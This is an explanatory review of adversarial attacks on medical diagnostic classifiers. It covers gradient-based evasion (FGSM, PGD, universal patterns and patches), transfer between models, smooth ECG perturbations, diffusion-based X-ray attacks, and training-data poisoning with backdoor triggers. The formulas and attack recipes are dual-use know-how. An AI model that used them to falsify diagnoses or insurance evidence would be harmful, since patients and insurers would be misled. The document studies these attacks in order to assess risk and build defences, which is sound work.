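# Adversarial Examples and Data Poisoning in Medical Diagnosis

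## What does it mean to mislead a diagnostic model deliberately?

A diagnostic classifier is a model trained to assign a medical input, such as a chest X-ray, to a category such as "pneumothorax" (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) or "no finding". Developers have built classifiers for X-rays, CT scans, photographs of moles and images of the retina. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the marketing of the first autonomous AI system for diagnosis (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*).

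Adversarial machine learning is the study of mistakes that people deliberately cause in a model by exploiting its dependence on data. Someone who wants a false diagnosis can tamper with the image that the classifier receives or the examples it learns from. The motive might be insurance money, or a doctor's wish to get a patient a treatment that an algorithm would refuse.

### How a classifier arrives at a diagnosis

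Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, describe two phases, training and use. During training, an algorithm processes a large set of images, each labelled with the right answer. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the mismatch between the model's outputs and the labels. A formula called the loss function measures that mismatch. Once the model is in use, the parameters normally stay fixed and the model applies them to new images.

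Radiologists can label each image by hand, but that is expensive, so many projects use software to extract labels from reports that radiologists have already written. Those reports have gaps because radiologists tend to record only what is relevant to the immediate clinical question. Experts also disagree. In one study that Kulkarni and colleagues cite, agreement between readers of chest X-rays ranged from 0.24 to 0.63, depending on the abnormality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wrong labels are therefore common in medical training data, which makes deliberately planted ones harder to detect.

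The trained model gives each image a score, say 0.81 for pneumothorax, and a cut-off turns the score into an answer. A lower cut-off detects more disease but raises more false alarms. Kulkarni and colleagues use an example to show how a single measure of success can mislead. Of 100 test cases, 10 have the disease, and the model flags 15 cases, 5 of them correctly. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is 85%, and its specificity, the share of healthy cases it identifies as healthy, is 89%. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it detects, is only 50%. A model that labelled every case healthy would have 90% accuracy and 0% sensitivity.

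Researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on the cut-off. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC can also make a model look better than it is when the disease is rare. All of these figures are usually averages over untampered test images. An attacker who wants one false diagnosis only has to push one image's score across the cut-off, and the AUROC does not measure how hard that is.

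### The route of one chest X-ray

Suppose a patient comes to hospital short of breath. *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues (2020), describes the steps that follow. The hospital registers the patient, a clinician orders an X-ray, and staff schedule it. A technologist takes the image, checks it, may add notes, and sends it to the PACS, the hospital's central image archive. A radiologist opens it at a workstation and sends an interpretation back to the archive. In a hospital with a diagnostic classifier, the model typically receives a copy from the archive and returns a score for the radiologist to consider. Later the hospital sends the insurer a claim made up of billing codes. Finlayson and colleagues report that by 2019 many US insurers were beginning to ask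 for images and text as proof.

Someone could interfere with a medical image at nearly every stage of its handling. At the scanner, staff decide how to position the patient and which of several exposures to keep. An intruder on the network could alter the image on its way to the archive, and someone with a password, stolen or legitimate, could alter it once it is there. Outside firms log in remotely to maintain the archive, as do off-site specialists to read images. Cawthra and colleagues rated the alteration of data as moderately likely in a system without protective measures, and the theft or abuse of credentials as highly likely. These ratings are expert judgements about a model hospital, so they don't show how often anyone has altered a scan.

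The classifier depends on the company that built it, the hospitals that provided its training images, and the people who labelled them. The clinic chooses which image and which codes to send to the insurer, so it would not need to break into anything to influence the insurer's model.

### Evasion, tampering and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that an already trained model gives the wrong answer, without changing the model. For example, the attacker could change every pixel of a chest X-ray by an amount too small to notice, so that the radiologist still sees a collapsed lung but the classifier returns "no finding". Researchers usually limit how much any one pixel or value may change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε.

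Evidence tampering is closer to forgery. Someone adds a tumour to a scan, or removes one, and so changes what the image shows. A classifier that then reports the added tumour has classified the forged image correctly, and a radiologist may believe the image too. The tampering would work just as well in a hospital without a classifier. Cawthra and colleagues list this danger without any reference to AI, warning that clinicians may not detect altered information and may misinterpret the image.

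In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training data before the patient arrives, so that the model learns something wrong. The fault can then affect any later patient whose image resembles the poisoned cases. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference vocabulary for the field, describes a variant called a backdoor, in which the model behaves normally until a particular mark or phrase, the trigger, appears in the input. Its example of a trigger is a square of white pixels. The attacker needs access to both the training data, to plant this kind of backdoor, and the later image, to activate it.

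The term "adversarial examples" usually means altered inputs given to a model after training. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, and Vassilev and colleagues use it this way, but Kulkarni and colleagues also apply it to poisoned training images.

### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model is a statement of these three things, and a claim that a classifier is "vulnerable" means little without one.

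In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one specific error, such as a pneumonia labeled "no finding", while in an untargeted attack any error counts. The distinction matters for a model that sorts X-rays into a dozen findings, but disappears for one that outputs only "benign" or "malignant", since each image then has only one possible wrong label.

Attackers' knowledge of the model varies more. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal parameters and, under Vassilev and colleagues' strict definition, also its training data and design. A black-box attacker does not know the parameters, but Goodfellow complains that the label covers very different situations. Some black-box attackers can submit test images and see the exact probabilities returned, others see only the final category, and others cannot submit images at all. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*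 (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the last case "no-box". A no-box attacker has to build a substitute model, craft an adversarial example against it, and hope that the example transfers, meaning that the hospital's model fails on the same image. Most of the medical attacks in the survey assume white-box access. Such experiments test how a model performs in the worst case, and an outsider could not simply repeat them.

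Papers are most often vague about what the attacker may submit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes five cases, from the most restricted attacker to the least.

| Case in Gilmer and colleagues | What the attacker may submit | Medical illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes nobody can detect | An X-ray that looks identical to the original, even side by side |
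| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | A photograph of a mole, rotated or cropped, that still plainly shows that mole |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real | Another patient's scan, or a synthetic one |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content | Any set of billing codes that includes the operation the clinic wants paid for |
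| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | An image for an automated system that no person checks |

The outcome also depends on who commits to a method first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on examples of the attack and, Goodfellow writes, usually wins. If the defender does, an attacker who knows the defence can design around it, which is called an adaptive attack and is far harder to stop. Hospitals mostly have to commit first because medical software is notoriously difficult to update.

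Gilmer and colleagues add a test of plausibility by asking whether someone with this aim would really choose this method. Their best-known case responds to research showing that carefully designed markings on a stop sign could fool a self-driving car's vision system. They point out that a vandal could knock the sign over instead. The same question applies in radiology, where a person who can rewrite pixels in the archive may also be able to swap in another patient's scan, with no knowledge of machine learning.

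### What counts as an adversarial example

Researchers disagree about the field's central term. On the narrow view, an adversarial example is a genuine input plus a small change. Dong and colleagues put it formally. Let *x* be an image with the correct label *y*, let *f* be the classifier and let δ be the change. Then *x* + δ is an adversarial example if

*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*, and the distance between *x* and *x* + δ is at most ε.

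The distance between the original and altered images is most often the largest change to any single pixel, called the L∞ norm. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) notes that many applications also require a human observer to give the same answer for both images. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes the definition based on small changes as often the most intuitive and widely accepted.

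Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", now prefers a broader definition that covers any input someone has deliberately crafted or chosen to make a model err. His example is a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He had altered no pixels, but the picture counts because he went out of his way to find a scene that would fool the model. Gilmer and colleagues agree that "what is important about an adversarial example is that an adversary supplied it". *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) calls it a common misunderstanding that adversarial changes must be imperceptible, while *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) deliberately returns to that requirement as the original meaning.

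The two views also differ on failed attempts. Under the formula above, an altered image that the classifier still labels correctly is not an adversarial example. Goodfellow counts it as one, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

The narrow definition is practical because a small enough change leaves the original label correct, so a computer can score thousands of attacks without asking a radiologist about each. Goodfellow accepts this but still calls the exercise a toy game, useful for basic research and remote from real security. A limit on pixel changes is also a poor measure of what people can see. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, yet Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images it counts as a large change under the usual measures. They also looked for a real system whose attacker would strictly need an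 indistinguishable change and found no compelling case.

Finlayson and colleagues describe a medical scenario that comes close to requiring invisible alterations. They imagine an insurer that runs photographs of moles through a classifier before paying for surgery and checks that each picture comes from the right patient. A fraudster could then no longer submit a photograph of someone else's mole and might turn to invisible alterations. But an auditor would probably have no clean original for comparison, so the alteration would only need to look unsuspicious.

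The choice of definition determines how much ordinary medical practice comes under suspicion. Doctors often take several pictures of the same lesion. Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) predicts that many who would never send an insurer a fake image would be comfortable rotating a real one or picking whichever picture gave them the best chance. A cherry-picked photograph contains no perturbation, so the narrow definition misses it. The broad definition covers it but depends on intent, which nobody can determine from the image because a dermatologist may have good or bad reasons for choosing a camera angle. The broad definition is still better for judging risk in health care because it covers the methods that are easiest for an attacker to use. The narrow one remains useful for laboratory measurements, provided that researchers state their perturbation budget.

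### From spam filters to X-rays

Finlayson and colleagues date the first formal description of adversarial inputs to 2004, when researchers studied how spammers got past email filters. Vassilev and colleagues trace poisoning to computer security too, with attacks in 2006 on a system that generated worm signatures and in 2008 on a spam filter. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues published evasion attacks on trained models, and late that year Christian Szegedy and colleagues, including Goodfellow, showed that imperceptible changes could make deep image classifiers fail. A 2014 paper by Goodfellow and two co-authors contained the field's best-known example, a picture of a panda that a classifier labeled a gibbon after a faint change. Goodfellow says engineered mistakes interested few people until about 2013 because image models still made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures. Attacks on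 medical classifiers followed in 2018, when Paschali and colleagues attacked models for skin lesions and brain scans, and Finlayson's group fooled three accurate medical image classifiers.

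## How can a change too small to see reverse a diagnosis?

In a typical evasion attack, no pixel changes enough for anyone to notice. But many classifiers take in about fifty thousand pixels, and the attacker can make each one slightly brighter or darker. If all these changes push the model's score in the same direction, together they can move it across the cut-off and reverse the diagnosis. The attacker therefore has to find out how the model responds to every pixel.

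### The loss gradient

The attacker can use the same loss function as the training algorithm. For a patient with a pneumothorax, a common choice is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to pneumothorax and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.02 for a confident correct answer (*p* = 0.98) and 3.0 for a confident wrong one (*p* = 0.05).

The training algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker who wants to increase the loss runs nearly the same calculation, but keeps the parameters fixed and calculates how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The result is a list of numbers, one per pixel, called the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The model's answer gets worse if the attacker brightens pixels with positive numbers or darkens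 pixels with negative ones. Anyone who has the model's parameters can compute the list quickly with standard machine-learning software.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and two co-authors introduced in 2014, turns this list into an attack in one step. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, give the formula as

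*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)).

Here *x* is the original image, *x*′ the altered one, *y* the correct label and *f*(*x*) the model's output. *L* is the loss, and ∇ₓ*L* is its gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, +1 or −1. Multiplying by the perturbation budget ε then moves every pixel by exactly the permitted amount. Because the budget limits each pixel separately, the attacker loses nothing by using all of it, even on pixels that matter little. To get one particular wrong label, the attacker puts that label in place of *y* and subtracts the second term instead of adding it.

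### A linear example

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a score *s*. It converts the score to a probability of disease with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 means 50%. Suppose the image is 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 pixels), brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Suppose also that a healthy patient's X-ray scores −1, which gives a disease probability of 27%.

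The attacker may change each pixel by ε = 1/255, a single step on the usual 256-level grey scale. For a linear model the best perturbation is δ = ε · sign(*w*), where *w* is the list of weights, as Liu (2025) explains in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*. The attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens those with negative ones. FGSM gives the same answer, because for a healthy patient's image the gradient has the same signs as the weights. One pixel adds 0.01 × 1/255 to the score, or about 0.00004. Together they add

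50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.97.

The score rises from −1 to 0.97 and the disease probability from 27% to 72%. With a cut-off at 50%, the model now labels a healthy patient as diseased.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel gets brighter or darker at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.009. That changes the probability by less than 0.2 percentage points. The chosen perturbation moves the score 224 times as far. This factor is the square root of the number of pixels, so the attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the size of the image. On a 56-by-56-pixel image with the same weights and the same limit on each pixel's change, the attack would add only 0.12 to the score and raise the probability from 27% to 29%.

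Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, made a similar comparison on real classifiers. They shuffled the values of adversarial perturbations to random positions, which kept the amount of noise but destroyed its direction. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease had an AUROC of 0.86 on clean photographs, 0.85 with the shuffled noise and 0.44 with the original noise. Larger shuffled perturbations began to harm this model too. On images of lymph-node tissue, shuffled noise had no measurable effect at any size they tested.

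### What carries over to deep networks

Diagnostic classifiers are deep networks, which pass an image through many layers and are not linear. Over a small enough change, though, the loss of a deep network behaves almost as if it were:

*L*(*x* + δ) ≈ *L*(*x*) + ∇ₓ*L*(*x*) · δ.

The same argument applies with the gradient in place of the weights. Goodfellow's 2014 paper attributed adversarial examples to this near-linear behaviour in inputs with very many dimensions. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* points out that linear models and other kinds of machine learning are vulnerable too, so the weakness is not limited to deep networks. It also cites research that links the weakness to how steeply the loss can rise near a given input.

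The exact arithmetic does not carry over. In a linear model every pixel's weight is the same for all images, whereas in a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes. A direction that raises the loss at the start may no longer raise it halfway through a large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*))).

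The subscript *t* counts the steps, *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has exceeded its budget back to the edge of that budget. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, with a budget of 0.020 and steps of 0.005. Four upward steps take it to 0.520. A fifth would take it to 0.525, so the projection puts it back at 0.520. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel can move down again. Ma and colleagues used 20 steps, each one tenth of the budget. They describe the usual version, which starts from a random point within the budget, and call the version without the random start or the projection the basic iterative method.

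### Three diagnostic models in 2018

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) tested PGD on three diagnostic tasks. One classifier checked photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, serious enough to need a referral. Another separated chest X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" from those labeled "no finding". The third separated melanoma from benign moles in magnified photographs of skin. Each model was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The researchers trained it further on public medical images, which was the standard way to build such a classifier, and set aside 12 to 15% of those images for testing.

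They ran PGD for 20 steps with ε = 0.02. They also tried an adversarial patch, a picture that an attacker pastes over part of the image. A patch is plainly visible, so the perturbation budget does not apply to it. To design one, the researchers looked for the patch *P* that maximised the average of

log Pr(*ŷ* | *A*(*P*, *X*, *l*, *T*)).

In this expression, *ŷ* is the label the attacker wants and Pr is the probability that the model gives it. *A*(*P*, *X*, *l*, *T*) is the training image *X* with the patch *P* rotated and scaled by *T* and pasted in at location *l*. Because the average covers the whole training set and many positions and angles, a single patch works on nearly any image. For comparison, the researchers pasted in natural patches, each made from the real image that the model had most confidently given the target label.

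| Input | Retina: accuracy / AUROC | Chest X-ray: accuracy / AUROC | Skin: accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0% / 0.910 | 94.9% / 0.937 | 87.6% / 0.858 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% / 0.002 | 15.1% / 0.014 | 37.9% / 0.071 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% / 0.000 | 9.7% / 0.004 | 1.37% / 0.000 |
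| Natural patch | 78.5% / 0.828 | 92.1% / 0.539 | 67.5% / 0.482 |

An AUROC of zero is much worse than guessing, because it means the model scored every diseased image below every healthy one. The attacker could cause this by using the correct label of each image to push the score the other way. Under the white-box PGD attack, the models' average confidence was 100%, compared with 90 to 96% on clean images, so a rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have caught none of the wrong answers.

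The natural patches lowered accuracy on chest X-rays by less than three points, but they did more harm than that drop suggests, because the AUROC fell almost to chance. With an AUROC that low, accuracy can stay that high only if one label dominates the test set. The adversarial patches still did far more damage, so covering part of the image explains little of their effect.

For their black-box attacks, Finlayson and colleagues altered images to fool a second, independently trained model, then showed those images to the first. But the two models had the same architecture (arrangement of layers), ImageNet starting point, and training data. Bortsova and colleagues found that all the earlier black-box studies of medical imaging they reviewed also assumed shared training data. The black-box results therefore describe an attacker who can nearly rebuild the hospital's classifier, and even then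 the classifier got 38% of the skin images right.

### Why medical models needed smaller changes

Ma and colleagues repeated the white-box attacks on the same three tasks, again with ResNet-50 models, and looked for the smallest budget that would work. At ε = 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on retinal photographs and chest X-rays and to 0.4% on skin images. FGSM, which takes a single step, was weaker and left accuracy at about 1%, 2% and 30% respectively. They cite earlier work in which attacks on ordinary photographs, such as those in ImageNet, often needed more than 8/255. Adding more diagnoses made attacks easier. At only 0.3/255, FGSM left 16% accuracy on a chest X-ray model with two labels and 3% on one with four, although the four-label model was also less accurate to begin with.

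"Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems" gives two explanations. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture and the gradient is large over wide areas of them, so a small change has an effect in more places. The paper notes that this is only part of the answer, since some everyday photographs have complicated textures too. Its main explanation is that developers use networks that are too large for the task. ResNet-50 was built to distinguish a thousand kinds of everyday object, and a network with so much spare capacity can fit a simple medical task with a loss that rises very sharply around each image. The paper tests this by moving images step by step in two adversarial directions, one from the model's own gradient and one from substitute models. The loss rose steeply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around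 the everyday ones.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 8/255 figure comes from targeted attacks on everyday photographs with many possible labels, while Ma and colleagues used untargeted attacks, and the models in their main comparison had only two labels. The number of labels may therefore explain part of the difference between 1/255 and 8/255. The loss plots are better evidence that medical models are more sensitive, but they cover only a handful of images. A direct test of the explanation would compare large and small networks on the same diagnosis.

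Ma and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the attacks were easy to detect. They trained simple detectors on the classifier's internal features, the numbers its later layers compute from an image. One detector measured how densely training images with the same label surrounded a new image in this feature space. Its AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones was above 0.99 for all four attack methods and all three tasks. On everyday photographs, detectors of this kind often scored below 0.80 against some attacks. A detector trained only on FGSM images also recognised PGD images perfectly.

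The likely reason is that the attacks disturbed the medical models so much. When an attack succeeded on a photograph of a cat, the model's attention moved from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. On medical images it moved from the lesion to areas unrelated to the disease, and the internal features ended up far from those of any normal image. A change that is invisible to a person can therefore be easy to detect in the model's internal features. However, none of the four attacks was designed to avoid the detectors, whereas an adaptive attack would be.

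### One pattern for every patient

PGD requires a new calculation for each image, so the attacker has to obtain the patient's scan before it reaches the classifier. A universal perturbation avoids this because it is one fixed pattern that the attacker can prepare in advance and add to any image.

In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) built such patterns for seven architectures and three tasks: seven kinds of skin lesion, four conditions in cross-sectional retinal scans, and pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern. For each training image in turn, it uses FGSM to find a change that would fool the model on that image and adds the change to the pattern. It also limits the pattern's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, to 4% of an average image's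 norm for skin photographs and X-rays, and 6% for retinal scans.

The patterns worked on images that had not been used to create them. They changed the answer from Inception V3, a widely used architecture, for 92% of skin photographs, 70% of retinal scans and 82% of chest X-rays. Random patterns of the same size changed the answer for 14%, 1% and 2%. The attacked images tended to receive one of a few labels. Most of the skin photographs, for instance, were labeled as either an early skin cancer or a harmless fibrous growth.

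The researchers could also choose which label the model gave. One pattern, limited to 2%, made Inception V3 classify 94% of skin photographs as melanoma, compared with 12% under random noise. Some architectures were more resistant, and the same attack reached 40% on VGG16. On chest X-rays, untargeted patterns fooled the two VGG models only about half the time. Those models had still failed, because a model that gives everyone the same diagnosis produces that result on a test set with equal numbers of healthy and sick patients.

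Universal patterns were still less effective on architectures they weren't made for. When Hirano and colleagues tested patterns made for Inception V3 on other architectures, the patterns changed about 45% of answers on skin photographs, 10% on X-rays and 2% on retinal scans. Targeted patterns did no better than chance.

### When an attack works on a different model

Transfer matters because few outsiders will have a hospital's model. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) summarises research that links transfer to perturbations that align with the weights of the models involved. In the linear example, the perturbation would also raise the score of another hospital's model if that model's weights had mostly the same signs, but would act like random noise if the signs were unrelated.

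Bortsova and colleagues tested what makes models similar enough for attacks to transfer. They trained pairs of models, crafted perturbations on one and applied them to the other, changing each pixel by at most 0.02 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, or about two and a half grey levels. They varied the architecture, the training data and the initial weights, which were either pretrained on ImageNet or random. The table gives the AUROC of the attacked model, so a low figure means the attack transferred well. In every row, the attacked model had been pretrained on ImageNet and both models had the same medical training data.

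| Substitute model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, started from ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different architecture, started from ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different architecture, random start | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

On retinal photographs, sharing ImageNet pretraining mattered more than sharing an architecture. Attacks built on a substitute with a different architecture but the same ImageNet pretraining cut the target's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.24, while attacks built on a randomly initialized substitute barely lowered it. The effect of shared pretraining was weaker on X-rays. On lymph-node images, ImageNet pretraining improved neither the models' accuracy nor the attacks, and attacks transferred better between two randomly initialized models of the same architecture. Bortsova and colleagues suggest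 that the more a model relies on what it learned from ImageNet, the more it has in common with other models pretrained on it.

The attack also became much weaker when the researchers split one dataset in half and trained the target on one half and the substitute on the other, even though both halves came from the same source. Halving the substitute's training set again weakened the attack further on retinal photographs and X-rays. A real attacker would probably face larger differences, because a hospital's private images come from different scanners and patients than the attacker's.

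Recent studies report transfer rates well above those of Hirano and colleagues, but some of these figures are misleading. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested four convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet, and three vision transformers, a newer type that relates all parts of an image to one another. They report success rates of 72 to 82% for transfer between convolutional networks and 91 to 93% between transformers. However, they used models trained on ImageNet without training them on the medical tasks. They also counted every misclassified image as a success, although a model that has never learned the diseases would misclassify most clean images too. The success rate barely changed when the budget rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, as one would expect if the attack caused few of the errors. They did not test transfer from one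 type of network to the other.

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence. A foundation model in pathology is a large network trained on huge numbers of tissue images, often millions of slides, mostly without labels. Developers use it to turn an image into a list of features, then train a small classifier on those features for a particular diagnosis. If many products rely on a few foundation models, a weakness in one affects every product built on it.

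Wang and colleagues attacked the features rather than the small classifier. They used PGD to find one fixed noise pattern that made the features of an altered image as different as possible from those of the original. To keep the pattern from depending too heavily on a single model, they randomly hid parts of the image and switched off some of the model's internal connections during the search. Without these two steps, the pattern did more damage to the model they had trained it on and less to others.

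The researchers made the pattern on a model called UNI2-h and tested it on image patches of bowel cancer and normal tissue in nine classes. UNI2-h's accuracy fell to 12%, about the same as guessing. The same pattern also lowered the accuracy of two other models, Virchow2 from 97% to 26% and Prov-Gigapath from 96% to 49%, although the researchers had not used either model's parameters. A pattern made on several models at once lowered accuracy more evenly across models, but by less on each.

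The attack therefore transfers between these models far better than Hirano and colleagues found, perhaps because the foundation models resemble one another more closely than the older classifiers did. It still has limits. On a dataset from a different source, with new tissue classes, the same pattern lowered accuracy by only about 20 percentage points. The attacker also cannot choose which wrong answer a model gives, because the pattern disrupts the features and the resulting error depends on the model. This would suit someone who wants to cause errors in general better than someone who wants a particular diagnosis. The accuracy figures also refer to small patches of tissue, whereas a pathologist or a diagnostic system would usually judge a whole slide.

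### Changes that fit the data

Limiting how much each value can change keeps a perturbation small, but even small noise looks wrong in some kinds of data, such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. FGSM and PGD move each point up or down by a fixed amount, regardless of its neighbours. On a smooth curve, this leaves jagged, square-edged steps that no heart would produce.

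Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, solved this by building the smoothness into the attack. Their altered tracing is

*x*′ = *x* + (1/*m*) · Σ θ ⊛ *K*ᵢ.

The attacker adjusts θ, a raw perturbation with one value for each moment in the tracing. The symbol ⊛ means that each value of θ is replaced by a weighted average of neighbouring values, and *K*ᵢ is a set of bell-shaped weights. The formula averages the results from *m* = 5 such sets, from narrow to wide. PGD then runs on θ instead of the tracing, so every perturbation it produces is already smooth.

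The target was a 13-layer network that had won a 2017 competition to recognise heart rhythms from short single-lead recordings, the kind a smartwatch can make. It was right 88% of the time. The attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly. In one example, the network went from 100% confidence in atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, to 100% confidence in a normal rhythm. Two heart and medical specialists tried to tell altered tracings from originals in 100 pairs. They picked out 95% of the ordinary PGD tracings and 62% of the smooth ones, where guessing would give 50%. In *ECGadv* (2019), most people who compared them also found smooth perturbations harder to see than perturbations chosen for their small L2 norm, and the cardiologists gave the altered tracings the same diagnosis as the originals.

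Han and colleagues also checked whether such tracings were isolated cases. They added fresh random noise to one successful attack, smoothed the result and repeated this 1,000 times. All 1,000 new tracings still fooled the network. They could also join the left half of one to the right half of another and still fool the network. Adversarial tracings therefore fill regions around a real one, which makes them easier to find and harder to remove one by one.

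In a questionnaire, a plausible alteration must fit the patient's other answers. A model may use a patient's age, sex and medical history, and changing a pregnant patient's sex to male would be easy to notice. Liu attacked a system that chooses which health questions to ask and then predicts whether the person is at high risk of dying within four years. After each attack, software checked the altered answers against 247 medical rules and corrected any violations. One rule requires a pregnant patient to be female and aged 15 to 50.

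Averaged over seven budgets, the white-box attacks changed at least 33% of correct predictions, with FGSM the weakest and AutoAttack, a slow combination of four methods, the strongest at 65%. These averages overstate the danger because they include very large changes. Liu scaled all answers to run from −1 to 1 and tried budgets from 0.1 to 2.0, the largest of which lets an answer move across its whole range. Liu concedes that the largest changes, such as turning a 20-year-old into a 60-year-old, would be easy to spot. At the smallest budget, FGSM still succeeded 18% of the time and AutoAttack 37%, which is a serious failure rate for changes of at most a twentieth of the range. But many questionnaire answers come in fixed steps, which may rule out such small changes, and someone who wants a different result could lie instead.

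The newest attempts to make changes to X-rays look natural use image generators. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. The method compresses a real X-ray, adds noise to the compressed version and has the generator rebuild the image. The prompt contains a made-up word with no fixed meaning. The attack adjusts how the generator interprets the prompt until the classifier misclassifies the rebuilt X-ray, without editing any pixels directly.

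The attack reduced the AUROC of a model that detected atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, from 0.79 to 0.39. It reduced the AUROC of three models that each detected many diseases from around 0.8 to between 0.44 and 0.49. The altered images were closer to the originals than those from FGSM or PGD on three standard similarity measures. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 96% of the altered images in the atelectasis test and 74% in the many-disease test. In the other 26% of the many-disease images, the generator may have changed what the X-ray showed, which would be closer to evidence tampering than to evasion.

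Pal and colleagues present their attack as stronger than PGD, but the comparison is doubtful. In their tests, PGD lowered one ResNet's AUROC for atelectasis only from 0.76 to 0.75, while the white-box PGD attacks of Finlayson and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues brought similar networks to zero. Their version of PGD was probably weak. Compressing and rebuilding an X-ray can also blur away fine signs of disease, which would push the AUROC towards 0.5 without any attack. Their comparison doesn't include X-rays that the generator rebuilt without trying to fool the classifier. The method also needs the classifier's gradients, and Pal and colleagues leave for future work whether the images would fool a model whose internals the attacker cannot access.

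## How can altered training data make a model misdiagnose?

Data poisoning puts the error into the model, so the attacker does not have to alter an image for every wrong answer, as evasion requires. Training fits the model to the labels it is given, whether or not they are correct, so anyone who controls part of the training set can influence the diagnoses of later patients.

### Wrong labels, altered images and triggers

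The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker changes only the images' labels, for example by marking some melanomas as benign moles. The trained model then gives similar melanomas too low a malignancy score. A dermatologist who rechecked the photographs would see the mistakes, so attackers have a reason to look for methods that keep the labels correct.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters images but leaves the labelling to the legitimate developer. Suppose someone contributes photographs of benign moles, each with the same faint pattern added. A dermatologist correctly labels them benign, and the model learns to treat the pattern as evidence of a benign mole. If the attacker later adds the pattern to a photograph of a melanoma, the model may classify the melanoma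 as benign. Earlier clean-label attacks needed knowledge of the whole training set, which an outsider would rarely have. *Narcissus* (2022) removed that requirement and succeeded on non-medical images by altering only 0.05% of the training set.

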